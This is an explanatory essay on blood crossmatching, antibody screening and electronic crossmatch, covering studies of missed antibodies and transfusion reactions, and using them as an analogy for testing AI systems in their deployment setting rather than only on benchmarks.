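# Blood crossmatching as a model for testing AI systems in their intended setting

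## What does a crossmatch test that blood typing does not?

A crossmatch is a laboratory test that hospitals run before a blood transfusion. A technician mixes a little of the patient's plasma, the liquid part of blood, with red cells from the bag the patient is due to receive, and looks for a reaction. Blood typing, which comes earlier, sorts patients and donors into groups such as A-positive or O-negative so that a laboratory can match them by group. A patient and a donor of the same group can still be incompatible, and a crossmatch can reveal this before the transfusion starts.

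People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar choice between comparing systems by their scores on standard tasks and trying one system in the setting where it will be used. Whether the experience of blood banks supports the second approach depends on what each blood test can detect.

### Antigens, antibodies and blood groups

Red cells carry proteins and sugars on their surface that differ from person to person. Those that an antibody can bind to are called antigens. Antibodies are proteins in plasma, and each binds one particular antigen. They defend the body against infection, but a patient's antibodies can also bind to a donor's red cells and cause the body to destroy them. This destruction, called hemolysis, may start within hours of the transfusion or days later, and it can kill the patient. As of December 1, 2026, the International Society of Blood Transfusion's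 official registry listed 400 red cell antigens in 49 blood group systems.

Three of those antigens, A, B and D, determine the familiar blood groups. An A-positive person has A and D on the red cells and lacks B. ABO matters most because people have antibodies to the A or B antigens they lack, even without earlier exposure to another group's blood. Someone of group A has anti-B (the antibody to the B antigen) in the plasma, and someone of group O has both anti-A and anti-B, so even a first transfusion of the wrong ABO group can be fatal. RhD is the "positive" or "negative" part of the blood type, and an RhD-negative person usually makes anti-D only after exposure to RhD-positive cells. Duncan explains in *Pre-transfusion testing*, a chapter of the Canadian Blood Services guide, that laboratories take particular care to avoid giving RhD-positive blood to RhD-negative girls and women who may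 later have children, because anti-D can harm a fetus.

To type a patient's blood, a technician adds anti-A, anti-B and anti-D reagents to the patient's red cells and watches for clumping. Cells that clump with anti-A and anti-D but not with anti-B are A-positive. The technician then adds the patient's plasma to known group A and group B cells. Plasma from a group A patient should clump only the B cells. The ABO result stands if the two tests agree. Duncan writes that typing by hand takes about 15 minutes.

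That leaves almost 400 antigens untested. This is harmless for most patients because they have no antibodies to those antigens. The exceptions are mainly people who have been exposed to foreign red cells, through a transfusion or through a pregnancy in which the fetus inherited an antigen that the mother lacks. *Red Blood Cell Alloimmunization in Pregnancy*, a review article, describes how the antibodies form. Certain immune cells digest the foreign antigen and present it to T cells. The T cells then help B cells turn into plasma cells, which make the antibody.

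Estimates of how many people carry such antibodies vary. StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, gives 2% to 4% of the general population. *Prevalence and Specificity of Red Blood Cell Alloantibodies in Patients*, a study at a hospital in Meghalaya, India, found them in only 0.75% of patients and cites other studies with results from 0.13% to 1.71%. The Indian study found higher rates among women (1.12%, against 0.37% among men) and among patients with an earlier red cell transfusion (1.44%, against 0.49% among the rest), which fits the fact that pregnancy and transfusion can trigger these antibodies.

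The Kidd blood group system is named after a patient, Mrs. Kidd. In 1951, doctors found that she had made an antibody during pregnancy to a then unknown antigen on her fetus's red cells. The newborn died of hemolytic disease (Dean, 2005, *Blood Groups and Red Cell Antigens*). The antigen is now called Jka, and the antibody is called anti-Jka. Dean reports that 77% of white people, 92% of Black people and 73% of Asian people have Jka on their red cells. The others can make anti-Jka if they are exposed to Jka. An ordinary blood group label does not show whether a person carries Jka.

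### The antibody screen

After typing, the laboratory screens the patient's plasma for antibodies of this kind by mixing it with a small standard panel of red cells whose antigens the manufacturer has identified. The Australian and New Zealand Society of Blood Transfusion's *Guidelines for Transfusion and Immunohaematology Laboratory Practice* (2025) call for two or more group O cells, each from a single donor, which together carry 17 named antigens, including Jka. Group O cells have neither A nor B antigens, so the patient's ordinary anti-A or anti-B cannot clump them and confuse the result. Some of the cells must also come from people who inherited the same Kidd antigen from both parents, because these cells carry a double dose of it and react with weaker antibodies.

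A screen takes 30 to 60 minutes, according to Duncan. If any of the cells clump, the patient has an unexpected antibody, and the laboratory has to find out which. It tests the plasma against a larger panel (11 to 20 cells, according to StatPearls) and compares the reactions with the known antigens of each cell. Anti-Jka, for example, should clump only the cells that have Jka. ANZSBT normally accepts an identification when at least two cells with the antigen react and two cells without it do not. The laboratory then looks for donor units that lack the antigen. The whole investigation can take hours, or days if the patient has several antibodies.

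All of this happens without any blood from the donor. The panel cells stand in for whatever donor the patient may eventually get.

### The crossmatch, step by step

Testing donor and patient blood directly against each other is an older practice than the screen. *Historic milestones in the evolution of the crossmatch* (Sandler and Abedalthagafi, 2009) traces the idea to Ludwig Hektoen, a Chicago pathologist who proposed it in 1907. A year later, Reuben Ottenberg mixed the blood of a wife and her husband, saw no hemolysis, and transfused her blood into him. These early tests were done at room temperature and caught ABO mismatches. Patients who had previously been transfused or pregnant still occasionally had reactions that nobody could predict, until Robin Coombs and colleagues published the antiglobulin test in 1945.

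In an immediate-spin crossmatch, the technician suspends the donor's red cells in saline, adds the patient's plasma, spins the tube in a centrifuge for 15 to 30 seconds and looks at once for clumped or burst cells. According to *Computer Crossmatch* (2011), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for blood banks, this test mainly detects ABO incompatibility. This is because anti-A and anti-B are mostly IgM, a large type of antibody that can hold several red cells together. Most antibodies to the other antigens are IgG, a smaller type that coats the cells but does not usually bridge the gap between them, so a tube full of coated cells can look normal.

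The antiglobulin crossmatch makes that coating visible. In the test-tube version that StatPearls describes, it runs as follows:

1. The technician mixes a dilute suspension of the donor's red cells (2% to 5%) with the patient's serum or plasma.
2. The mixture sits at 37 °C, body temperature, for about 45 minutes. If the patient has an antibody to an antigen on those cells, it binds during this time.
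3. The technician washes the cells to remove antibody that has not bound. Loose antibody would use up the reagent that comes next.
4. The technician adds anti-human globulin, a reagent that binds to human antibodies and so links one coated cell to another.
5. After another spin, the technician looks for clumping. Clumps mean that the patient has an antibody to something on the donor's cells.

If nothing clumps, the technician can add "check cells" that already have IgG on them. These should clump. If they don't, the reagent was missing or had failed, and the negative result is invalid.

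The immediate-spin crossmatch takes about 15 minutes and the full crossmatch about an hour, according to *RBC Crossmatch*, a University of Toronto teaching page. Laboratories usually keep the full crossmatch for patients with a known antibody. For everyone else, ANZSBT permits the immediate spin or an electronic crossmatch, in which a computer checks the records and no blood is mixed.

The antibody screen uses the same antiglobulin chemistry as the long crossmatch, but its red cells come from a manufacturer's panel rather than the donor's own unit.

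### Patient's plasma, donor's cells

The standard crossmatch, or major crossmatch, mixes the patient's plasma with the donor's red cells. This combination can reveal the danger in a red cell transfusion, which is that antibodies already in the patient will attack the donor's cells. Explanations of the test sometimes reverse the two samples, and the Blood Project's *Knowledge Check*, a quiz for medical learners, uses the reversed version as its false statement.

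A minor crossmatch is the reverse test. It mixes the donor's serum or plasma with the patient's red cells to find donor antibodies that might attack the patient. It was once common, but by 1958 the first US blood bank standards treated it as optional, according to Sandler and Abedalthagafi. Nance, Hsu and colleagues (2004), in *Platelet matching for alloimmunized patients*, explain that laboratories dropped it once they began to screen all donors for antibodies, which looks for the same antibodies once per donation instead of once per patient. Blood Bank Guy's glossary entry *Minor Crossmatch* gives another reason, which is that a unit of red cells contains little plasma and the patient's own blood dilutes it. This is why group O red cells can go to a group A patient, although the minor crossmatch between them would be incompatible. US federal rules, reproduced in FindLaw's *Compatibility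 testing*, now require the minor crossmatch only for unscreened donor blood.

Some hospitals still run the minor crossmatch, though its results can be hard to use. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Acute hemolytic transfusion reaction mediated by anti-Jkb antibody in a pediatric patient*, describe a child in Chengdu, China, whose minor crossmatch was incompatible four times in a row. The doctors transfused anyway, and this did not harm the child. An antiglobulin test on the child's own cells was already positive before they came into contact with any of those donors' plasma, so the clumping probably had little to do with the donors.

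### One patient and one unit

Suppose a woman who needs blood is A-positive, lacks Jka, and made anti-Jka during a pregnancy. The blood bank has an A-positive unit from a donor who has Jka.

| Test | What the technician mixes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, patient | Her red cells with anti-A, anti-B and anti-D; her plasma with A and B cells | A-positive |
| Typing, donor unit | The donor's red cells with the same reagents | A-positive, so the groups match |
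| Antibody screen | Her plasma with the standard panel, some of which carries Jka | Positive; a larger panel identifies anti-Jka |
| Immediate-spin crossmatch | Her plasma with the donor's red cells, read at once | No clumping: ABO compatible |
| Antiglobulin crossmatch | Her plasma with the donor's red cells, after incubation, washing and anti-human globulin | Clumping: incompatible |

Both labels are correct, but they don't show that the unit is wrong for her, because the reagents for A, B and D don't detect Jka. The reverse part of ABO typing does mix her plasma with other people's cells, and some of those cells may well carry Jka. But the technician reads that test without the antiglobulin step usually needed to detect anti-Jka, which is mostly IgG. The immediate-spin crossmatch misses anti-Jka for the same reason.

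The screen shows that she has the antibody, but not whether this donor has the antigen. To find out, the laboratory must either type the unit for Jka or run the antiglobulin crossmatch. For a patient like her, ANZSBT requires both the crossmatch and a Jka-negative unit. Where 77% of donors carry Jka, roughly one A-positive unit in four would be suitable. In 2008 the College of American Pathologists sent laboratories a standard problem of this kind, a serum containing anti-Jka with donor cells to crossmatch against it. According to Sandler and Abedalthagafi, 1,821 laboratories reported carrying out an antiglobulin crossmatch.

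The antiglobulin crossmatch can also detect an antibody that the screen misses because its panel of two or three cells cannot carry every antigen. Tomlinson, Danaee and colleagues (2026), in *Haemolytic Transfusion Reactions (HTR)*, a chapter of the annual report of the UK's transfusion safety scheme, describe a patient who reacted within 24 hours because of an antibody to Wra, an uncommon antigen absent from the screening cells. A crossmatch uses the donor's own cells, so it tests for antibodies to any uncommon antigen they carry, such as Wra.

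Kidd antibodies can drop to undetectable levels within a few months, according to the University of Toronto's *Kidd System*. If the woman's anti-Jka has dropped that far, her screen is negative and both crossmatches show no clumping, even though it is the same Jka-positive unit. She may still have memory cells from the pregnancy, which can make the antibody again in large amounts once she receives the donor's cells.

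Something like this seems to have happened to the child in Chengdu, who was 16 months old and had a severe inherited anemia. The unit for the third transfusion carried Jkb, the counterpart of the Jka antigen, but the major and minor crossmatches were both compatible. Within two hours the child had a fever and tea-colored urine, and over three days the hemoglobin level fell from 62 to 28 grams per liter. Xu and Chen suspect a revived antibody from the first transfusion, two weeks earlier, but they could not confirm this because they had not run an antibody screen just after that transfusion.

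The record of an earlier result protects such a patient. ANZSBT requires antigen-negative blood for anyone with a history of a clinically significant antibody, even if no current test can find it. The rule works only if the staff treating the patient see that record. Of the 59 hemolytic reactions that UK hospitals reported for 2025, Tomlinson and colleagues count six in patients with a known history of antibodies. In one, a hospital transferred a patient with known anti-Jka and left the antibody out of the handover. In the other five, the information was on a shared database that staff opened only after the transfusion.

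### The corresponding terms in AI testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems across settings. The deployment context is the users, inputs, tools, workflow and oversight in the place where someone will use a system. The configured system is the exact model version with its instructions, tools, data sources and settings, as it will run there. A deployment test tries out the configured system, before full release, on the cases, users or workflow of its deployment context.

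Suppose a clinic wants a language model to draft replies to patients' messages. The model's score on a benchmark of medical exam questions is the same for every clinic that considers buying it. The deployment context includes this clinic's nurses, the two languages its patients write in, and the software that holds its records. The configured system is the model plus the clinic's instructions and the model's access to those records. For a deployment test, the clinic might have the system draft replies to several hundred of last year's messages and ask the nurses to check every draft.

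Blood banks already test their own software in a similar way. FDA expects a bank that adopts an electronic crossmatch to perform "user validation", which means testing the new process in the environment where it will run, even if FDA has already cleared the program.

The proposed correspondence is as follows:

| Blood transfusion | AI deployment |
|---|---|
| Donor unit | AI system, as configured |
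| Patient | Deployment context |
| Blood group | Benchmark category or score |
| Serological crossmatch (plasma with the donor's own cells) | Deployment test |

In this analogy, the Jka antigen on the donor's cells corresponds to a trait of the AI system that is harmless in most places, and the recipient's anti-Jka antibody corresponds to a feature of one setting that turns the trait into a fault. For example, a model might read 04/05 as April 5. Nobody would notice in a clinic that writes the month first, but in one that writes the day first, the misreading could send a patient to an appointment a month early.

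The table has no row for the antibody screen, in which the laboratory tests the patient's plasma against standard cells before choosing a donor. A benchmark tests only the AI system, not the clinic. The nearest equivalent to a screen would be a survey of the clinic's date formats, languages, record software and unusual cases, checked against a list of known faults in AI systems.

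## How often does the crossmatch catch what typing and screening missed?

If a laboratory has only typed the donor and patient, an antiglobulin crossmatch will find incompatible blood for up to a few patients in every hundred. The crossmatch rarely finds anything that matters once the laboratory has also screened the patient's plasma and found no antibodies, and many of its positive results are then false alarms. Modern blood banks screen routinely, so whether they still need the crossmatch depends on how much it adds after screening.

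### What typing alone would miss

The share of patients with a positive antibody screen is a rough measure of how many would be at risk if blood were matched by type alone, and it differs between populations. *Is It Time to Switch from Conventional Coombs Crossmatching* (Baiju, Rafi and colleagues, 2023) reports antibodies in six of 1,500 patients (0.4%) awaiting gynecological or obstetric surgery in Kerala, India. *Safety issues related to the electronic cross-matching of blood in mainland China* (Wang, Liu and Liu, 2019) reports them in 0.61% of 40,630 samples. *The impact of the type and screen test policy* (Chow, 1999) reports a rate of 1.83% at a Hong Kong hospital, which includes false positives and antibodies that seldom do harm. It also cites rates of 3% to 5% for white patients.

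Not all of these patients would have received incompatible blood, because some donors lack the relevant antigen. Baiju and colleagues cite a survey of Indian donors in which 20% had the E antigen and 81.5% had Jka. If a patient with anti-E receives two units picked at random from such donors, the chance that at least one carries E is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. For a patient with anti-Jka, the chance of receiving at least one unit with Jka is about 97%.

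The Kerala results fit this pattern. The laboratory also crossmatched all 1,500 patients, and the crossmatch was incompatible for only two of the six with antibodies. Baiju and colleagues count the other four patients' antibodies as ones the crossmatch would have missed. It did not detect them, but the units tested may still have been safe for these patients. For example, two of the six patients had anti-D. Such patients already get RhD-negative blood because of their type, and that blood is safe for them and should give a compatible crossmatch. The crossmatch result may therefore have been correct for all four units, but the hospital would learn only from the screen that these patients need specially selected blood next time.

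*Serological and Clinical Evaluation of Incompatible Crossmatches Encountered in Pre-transfusion Testing* (Badoni, Kusum and Raturi, 2026) covers 18 months at a laboratory in Dehradun, in northern India, where 46 of 34,631 crossmatches (0.13%) were incompatible. The indirect antiglobulin test, which the antibody screen also uses, was positive in all 46 cases, so a screen would probably have detected a problem each time. Only 24 of the 46 were caused by antibodies to a foreign antigen. Sixteen patients had antibodies against their own red cells, and in six the cause was daratumumab, a cancer drug that is itself an antibody and interferes with these tests. A different donor would seldom have solved the problem for those 22 patients.

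### The McMaster study

Researchers at McMaster University in Canada studied what the crossmatch adds after a negative screen by running it after transfusion instead of before (Heddle, O'Hoski and colleagues, 1992, *A prospective study to determine the safety of omitting the antiglobulin crossmatch*). They enrolled 9,128 patients over two years. The screen was negative for 8,936 of them (97.9%), of whom 2,404 received a total of 10,899 units of blood. The laboratory crossmatched these units, and staff watched the patients for signs of hemolysis and tested their blood.

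This study is unusually informative because of the order of events. Ordinarily, a unit that fails the crossmatch goes back into the refrigerator, and nobody learns whether it would have harmed the patient.

Of the 10,899 units, 168 (1.5%) were incompatible. They had gone to 119 patients in 130 transfusion episodes, where an episode covers all the transfusions a patient received within 24 hours. In 103 of the 130 episodes (79%), the result was a false positive. In the other 27, the crossmatch detected an IgG antibody, which is the kind of problem the test is meant to find. No patient in those 27 episodes showed clinical or laboratory evidence of hemolysis. Heddle and colleagues concluded that hospitals could leave out the antiglobulin crossmatch after a negative screen without putting patients at risk.

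The incremental yield of a test is the share of cases in which it finds a real problem that earlier tests missed. The crossmatch's yield depends on what counts as a real problem. If an IgG antibody counts, the crossmatch found 27 episodes among 2,404 patients, or about 1 for every 90 patients. If only hemolysis counts, it found none. A blood bank that had crossmatched before transfusing would have held back 168 units and looked for replacements, with no benefit that the study could detect.

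However, 27 harmless episodes cannot rule out much. If one in ten such transfusions caused hemolysis, there would still be a 6% chance of seeing none in 27. By the usual 95% standard, the result excludes only rates of harm above about 10.5%. The study as a whole is more reassuring. Patients received 10,899 units without any hemolysis that a crossmatch could have prevented, so a risk above about 1 in 3,600 units is unlikely. The study was too small to detect a risk of one in several hundred thousand.

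### From a missed antibody to a harmed patient

Smaller and older studies support the same conclusion. Cordle and colleagues compared the two tests in 3,380 patients in 1990. Wang and colleagues reported a positive crossmatch in about 0.6% of cases with a negative screen.

Chow describes a 1977 calculation that explains why so few of the missed antibodies cause trouble. Boral and Henry examined 12,848 blood specimens and found 283 antibodies in 247 patients. Their screening cells could detect 96.11% of these antibodies, so a screen would have missed 11. But a missed antibody is dangerous only if the donor carries the matching antigen. After accounting for how common those antigens were among donors, Boral and Henry estimated that typing and screening was 99.99% effective in preventing incompatible transfusions.

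Another estimate is that screening misses a clinically significant antibody about once in 17,000. Neither Chow nor Wang and colleagues state whether this means patients, samples or units, so it is hard to compare with the other estimates. Wang and colleagues credit it to a 1986 article by Garratty, while Chow traces it to studies presented to an FDA advisory committee in 1981, which led the agency to relax its crossmatch rules. In British quality tests cited by Wang and colleagues, laboratories missed 6.65% of antibodies when screening samples in 1984–85 and 0.07% in 1996–97. The 1981 figure may therefore overstate the risk from antibodies to antigens that the screening cells carry, but better technique doesn't help detect antibodies to antigens that the cells lack.

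Screening can miss an antibody to a rare antigen when the screening cells lack that antigen. Garratty (2002), in *Screening for RBC antibodies*, later estimated the risk of a clinically significant hemolytic reaction from such a miss at about 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 1 million transfusions. Manufacturers were receiving requests to add three such antigens, including Wra, to their screening cells, but Garratty found no data to justify the considerable expense.

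These figures differ by a factor of thousands because they count different things:

| What counts as a miss | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any incompatible crossmatch after a negative screen | 1 in 65 units | Heddle and colleagues |
| An incompatible crossmatch caused by an IgG antibody | 27 episodes in 2,404 patients | Heddle and colleagues |
| A clinically significant antibody that the screen did not detect, in studies from 1981 or earlier | 1 in 17,000 | Chow |
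| A significant hemolytic reaction due to a rare antigen missing from the screening cells | 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 1 million transfusions | Garratty |

The numbers in this table can be used to argue for or against the crossmatch, but the last row matters most for patients.

Even that risk can lead to a death. Milkins, in the UK transfusion safety scheme's report for 2015, describes an elderly man with a bone marrow disorder who received blood that the hospital had issued after an electronic crossmatch. He developed severe back and abdominal pain after 160 milliliters of the first unit. Staff stopped the transfusion at once, but he died about 12 hours later. His antibody screen was still negative after the reaction. When the laboratory then ran an antiglobulin crossmatch, it found the unit incompatible. He had anti-Wra, and the donor was one of the roughly 1 in 1,000 white people who carry Wra.

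An antiglobulin crossmatch before the transfusion would very probably have saved him. Milkins found no earlier report of a death from anti-Wra, but the UK scheme had received seven reports of acute reactions caused by the antibody in 2012–2014 and three in 2015, after none in 2008–2011. One possible reason for the increase is that electronic issue, which skips the serological crossmatch, grew from 42% to 67% in the UK between 2008 and 2015. The McMaster study is consistent with these cases, since it was far too small to be likely to include one.

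### Anti-Mur and the limits of a standard panel

Garratty's estimate assumes that the antigens missing from the screening cells are rare among donors, which is not true everywhere. Wang and colleagues studied whether an electronic crossmatch would be safe at Suining Central Hospital in Sichuan, China, where they worked. Between 2011 and 2016, 40,228 samples passed their computer check, meaning that the blood groups matched and the screen had found no antibodies. Staff also ran a serological crossmatch on every sample, using the chemical polybrene instead of the antiglobulin reagent. Six samples were incompatible, about 1 in 6,700, and all six patients had the antibody anti-Mur.

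According to Wang and colleagues, about 7% of Chinese people and 10% of Thai people carry the Mur antigen, which is rare among white and Black people. *Serological best practices* (Leung, Price and Clarke, 2025), a guide from Canadian Blood Services, puts the frequency of the group of related antigens that includes Mur at 6% to 15% among people of Asian ancestry and 0.1% to 0.2% among people of European descent.

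The Suining laboratory had screened its patients with cells from a Chinese manufacturer. For the six patients who failed the crossmatch, it repeated the screen with three other brands, one Chinese and two imported. None of the four brands reliably covered Mur. The two imported brands did not include it, one Chinese brand did not list it, and it was uncertain whether the other covered it.

The hospital found Mur-negative blood for all six patients, so nobody knows whether the original units would have harmed them. Leung and colleagues write that antibodies of this group have rarely caused hemolytic transfusion reactions, although they mention one patient who died after receiving a single unit.

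Standard panels suit the countries that designed them. *Guidelines for pre-transfusion compatibility procedures in blood transfusion laboratories* (Milkins, Berryman and colleagues, 2012) lists the antigens that British screening cells must carry, based partly on UK data about delayed transfusion reactions. Neither Mur nor Wra is on the list. Leung and colleagues point out that a patient in Canada with an antibody of the Mur group is unlikely to receive blood with the antigen, because few donors there have it. In Sichuan, about one donor in 14 has it, if the 7% figure holds there. At Chow's hospital in Hong Kong, an antibody to the same group of antigens was the most common clinically significant antibody.

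A standard panel can thus miss antibodies when a laboratory uses it on a population that its makers did not have in mind. The laboratory cannot tell from the result, because a patient with anti-Mur then gets the same negative screen as a patient with no antibodies.

AI benchmarks can have gaps of this kind. A benchmark compiled from US clinic records would contain few dates written day first. A model that reads 04/05 as April 5 would lose no points for doing so, and a clinic that writes the day first would find the fault only by testing the model on its own messages.

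Crossmatching in Suining showed that screening was missing anti-Mur, but it is a poor way to find patients with this antibody. If 7% of donors carry Mur and the laboratory crossmatched one unit for each patient, six failures suggest that about 85 patients had anti-Mur. Nearly 80 of them would have passed the crossmatch as well as the screen because their unit lacked Mur, and they would have left the hospital with no record of the antibody. Wang and colleagues recommend better screening cells, which for Chinese patients should carry Mur and four other antigens. A laboratory with such cells would find these patients before it chose a donor.

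At other hospitals in Asia, the crossmatch has found nothing that typing and screening missed. In Kerala, none of the 1,494 patients with a negative screen had an incompatible crossmatch, and Baiju and colleagues put the safety of typing and screening at 100%. That claim is too strong, because a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 500 could still produce zero failures in 1,494 patients. But they also cite Agrawal (2014), in which the screen and the crossmatch agreed for all 45,373 patients. That study was slightly larger than the one in Suining, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Local antigens and the choice of screening cells probably account for much of it.

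### Why the screen can be the more sensitive test

In British guidance, Milkins and colleagues describe the antibody screen as "more reliable and sensitive" than a serological crossmatch for finding a red cell antibody, even though the crossmatch uses the actual donor's cells.

Screening can detect some weak antibodies that a crossmatch misses, mainly because some screening cells carry a double dose of antigen. A donor with one copy of the Jka gene and one of the Jkb gene often has less Jka on each red cell, and a weak anti-Jka may not visibly react with those cells. The guidelines therefore require at least one screening cell with a double dose for each of six antigens, including Jka and Jkb, but the laboratory can't choose the donor's cells this way.

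By a rough calculation, nearly two thirds of white donors who carry Jka have only a single dose of it. A crossmatch with one of their units could miss a weak anti-Jka that the screen would catch, and the patient would then receive cells that the antibody can attack. About 77% of white people have Jka, and the other 23% must have two copies of another version of the Kidd gene. If people inherit their two copies independently, that other version makes up 48% of the Kidd genes in the population (the square root of 0.23) and Jka makes up 52%. About 27% of people then have a double dose of Jka and 50% have a single dose.

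Milkins and colleagues give two further reasons. Manufacturers store screening cells in a fluid that preserves the antigens, and technicians often prepare the donor's cells by hand, which makes the test less uniform and risks mixing up two donors' samples.

The screen can also miss weak antibodies. The UK report for 2015 includes a patient with anti-Jka who became jaundiced and passed dark urine after a transfusion. Before the transfusion, the analyzer had marked the patient's sample as doubtful, but a repeat test was negative. When hospital staff looked at the reactions again by eye, they saw weak positives.

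For antigens that the panel covers, the standard test is usually more sensitive than the crossmatch, which has the advantage only for antigens that the panel leaves out. This weakens any general claim that testing in the real setting finds more problems. The makers of a panel can choose the cells most likely to reveal an antibody, and the makers of an AI benchmark can likewise fill it with difficult cases. But a clinic that tests a model on several hundred ordinary patient messages may get only one or two about a dangerous drug combination.

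### What gets past both tests

A crossmatch after a negative screen would not have prevented most of the hemolytic reactions in the UK's 2025 figures. Hospitals reported 59 reactions, and Tomlinson and colleagues classify 33 of them as delayed, meaning that signs of hemolysis appeared more than 24 hours after the transfusion. Many of these patients had an old antibody whose level had fallen too low to detect. Anti-Wra caused only one of the 59 reactions.

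Panja and Upreti (2025), in *Delayed Hemolytic Transfusion Reaction With Acute Kidney Injury Due to Anti-E Antibody*, describe a typical sequence. A 43-year-old woman in Manchester, England, had severe anemia from heavy menstrual bleeding. Her antibody screen was negative, and her hemoglobin rose from 48 to 72 grams per liter after she received two units of red cells. A week later she was back in hospital with blood in her urine, exhaustion and signs of kidney damage, and her hemoglobin had dropped to 65. Even then the direct antiglobulin test, which detects antibody on the patient's circulating red cells, was negative. A regional laboratory eventually identified anti-E, and the transfusion records showed that one of the two units carried the E antigen. She recovered within about a week.

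Every standard screening panel includes E, so the choice of panel cells does not explain the missed antibody. Panja and Upreti conclude that the patient had been exposed to the antigen before and that the new transfusion reactivated her immune response. A crossmatch would probably have missed the antibody too, because it tests the same plasma for the same antibody. The best clue was her history of two earlier transfusion reactions, but no details were available about those reactions or any antibody tests that followed them.

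Kidd antibodies often fade this way. Xu and Chen, who described the child in Chengdu, cite studies in which 40% to 60% of them disappeared. The child's antibody faded too, and the antibody screen was negative again at the latest follow-up. The hospital has put a warning on the child's record that all future units must lack Jkb.

Nobody knows exactly how often delayed reactions happen. Panja and Upreti cite a range of 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 5,000 transfusions. Espinosa and Steinsvåg (2024), in *Haemolytic transfusion reactions caused by non-ABO red cell antibodies*, counted the reports that Norwegian hospitals filed between 2004 and 2020 and found a rate of 1 in 47,000 units for acute and delayed reactions together. Missed cases may explain much of the difference. In the UK's 2015 report, 19 of 26 patients with ordinary delayed reactions had no obvious symptoms, and doctors recognized their reactions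 only from laboratory results. Even the lowest of these estimates is at least ten times Garratty's figure for reactions caused by rare antigens missing from the screening cells.

Some patients destroy red cells for reasons mostly unrelated to the match between donor and recipient. One patient in the 2015 report had black plasma and a collapsing circulation because of antibodies to flucloxacillin, an antibiotic. Another may have had a bacterial infection that the transfusion made worse. Hyperhemolysis, in which the body destroys the patient's own red cells along with the donor's, is harder to classify, and doctors sometimes find no new antibody to explain it. It accounted for 16 of the 59 UK reactions in 2025 and five of the six deaths that Tomlinson and colleagues link to hemolysis. Fourteen of the 16 patients had sickle cell disease. Screens and crossmatches also cannot detect bacteria in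 the bag, an allergy to proteins in the donor's plasma, or a transfusion that is too fast for a weak heart.

Both tests also depend on the plasma coming from the right patient. Milkins and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 2,000 samples comes from the wrong patient, usually because someone mislabeled a tube. The laboratory can then screen and crossmatch the sample correctly and still approve blood that was matched to somebody else. The British guidelines therefore recommend a second sample from any new patient before transfusion, unless the hospital identifies patients electronically at the bedside.

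Staff must also act on the result. In 2015 a UK patient with two known antibodies, anti-K and anti-Fya, developed a fever and violent shivering during a transfusion. The unit carried the K antigen. According to Milkins's account, the crossmatch had been incompatible, but an experienced scientist working under pressure had neither investigated the result nor held the unit back.

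## Why have many crossmatches been replaced by a check of records?

Once laboratories relied on the antibody screen to find antibodies other than those against ABO antigens, the crossmatch served mainly to confirm ABO compatibility in patients with a negative screen. A computer can do this by comparing the recorded blood groups of the patient and the donor unit, a method called the electronic crossmatch. The software applies fixed rules and displays a warning if the groups are incompatible or data are missing.

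The University of Alberta's teaching page *Electronic (Computerized) Crossmatch* stresses that the check confirms only ABO compatibility. A blood bank that relies on it therefore depends more heavily on its antibody screen, as FDA points out.

### Michigan's first 138,000 checks

The University of Michigan's hospital blood bank introduced the electronic crossmatch in 1992, after AABB, the US association of blood banks, granted it an exemption from its standards. *Historic milestones in the evolution of the crossmatch* reports that the blood bank used the method for 14,021 patients between February 1992 and March 1993. By 1995 it had done more than 138,000 electronic crossmatches with no ABO-incompatible transfusions, according to Mazepa, Raval and Park (2014), in *Pathology Consultation on Electronic Crossmatch*.

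There were no failures in 138,000 checks, so the true failure rate is unlikely to be above about 1 in 46,000. Michigan had no comparison group, though, and ABO-incompatible transfusions are rare with a serological crossmatch too. The result is good evidence that the computer was not much worse than the test it replaced, but it cannot show that the computer was better.

US regulators were slow to allow the change. Until September 2001, federal rules required a serological crossmatch, and a blood bank needed FDA's written approval to use a computer instead. FDA gave the first approval in March 1994 and had approved 33 of the country's more than 5,000 blood establishments by the time the rule changed. It knew of no serious injury or death from the practice at any of the 33.

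Hospitals wanted the change because they needed blood faster for trauma surgery and liver transplants, and to save money. Sandler and Abedalthagafi cite one hospital that cut the cost of compatibility testing by 40% when it dropped the crossmatch entirely. Dropping only the antiglobulin step and keeping the immediate-spin crossmatch would have saved 30%, so most of the saving came from relying on the antibody screen rather than from the computer check.

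The immediate-spin crossmatch can also give wrong results. A very large amount of antibody can prevent the cells from clumping, which makes incompatible blood look safe. Antibodies that react only in the cold can clump cells that would be harmless in the body. Mazepa and colleagues report that some specialists therefore consider the computer the safer way to check ABO compatibility.

### What the computer needs to know

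A blood bank can use the electronic crossmatch for a patient only under these conditions, which Mazepa and colleagues and FDA describe in similar terms:

- The laboratory has determined the patient's ABO group twice, at least once from a current sample.
- The current antibody screen shows no clinically significant antibody.
- The patient's records show no such antibody in the past.
- The laboratory has confirmed the ABO group of the donor unit.
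- The blood bank has validated the software on its own premises, and the software warns staff about incompatible or conflicting groups.

The computer check also can't replace a crossmatch when the patient's ABO results show an unexplained discrepancy. Such a discrepancy can occur after a stem cell transplant, which may change the patient's blood group.

FDA expects the blood bank to validate the system by entering matching, conflicting and missing results and checking that every unacceptable combination triggers a warning. The bank must repeat the relevant tests after it upgrades the software, changes the hardware or revises a procedure. A long record of trouble-free use does not count as validation, because ordinary work may never have produced the unusual cases that a planned test includes.

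British guidelines also require the software, not staff, to determine which patients qualify. Where a laboratory has no working, validated system, Milkins and colleagues make the antiglobulin crossmatch the default. Automation also brings the risk that staff will trust it too much. *Using Information Technology for Safe Transfusion* (2023), a guide from SHOT, the UK's transfusion safety scheme, recommends "hard stops", points at which the software will not continue.

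### Two tracks for patients

The 2025 guidelines from ANZSBT divide patients according to what the laboratory knows about their antibodies:

| The patient's clinically significant antibodies | Donor unit | Crossmatch |
|---|---|---|
| None, now or in the past | ABO and RhD compatible | Electronic or immediate-spin |
| Found in the current sample | Also lacks the matching antigen | Antiglobulin |
| Found in the past but no longer detectable | Also lacks the matching antigen | Antiglobulin |

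In the last row, the choice of unit protects the patient against the faded antibody. The crossmatch is still useful because it may reveal another antibody that the patient has made since.

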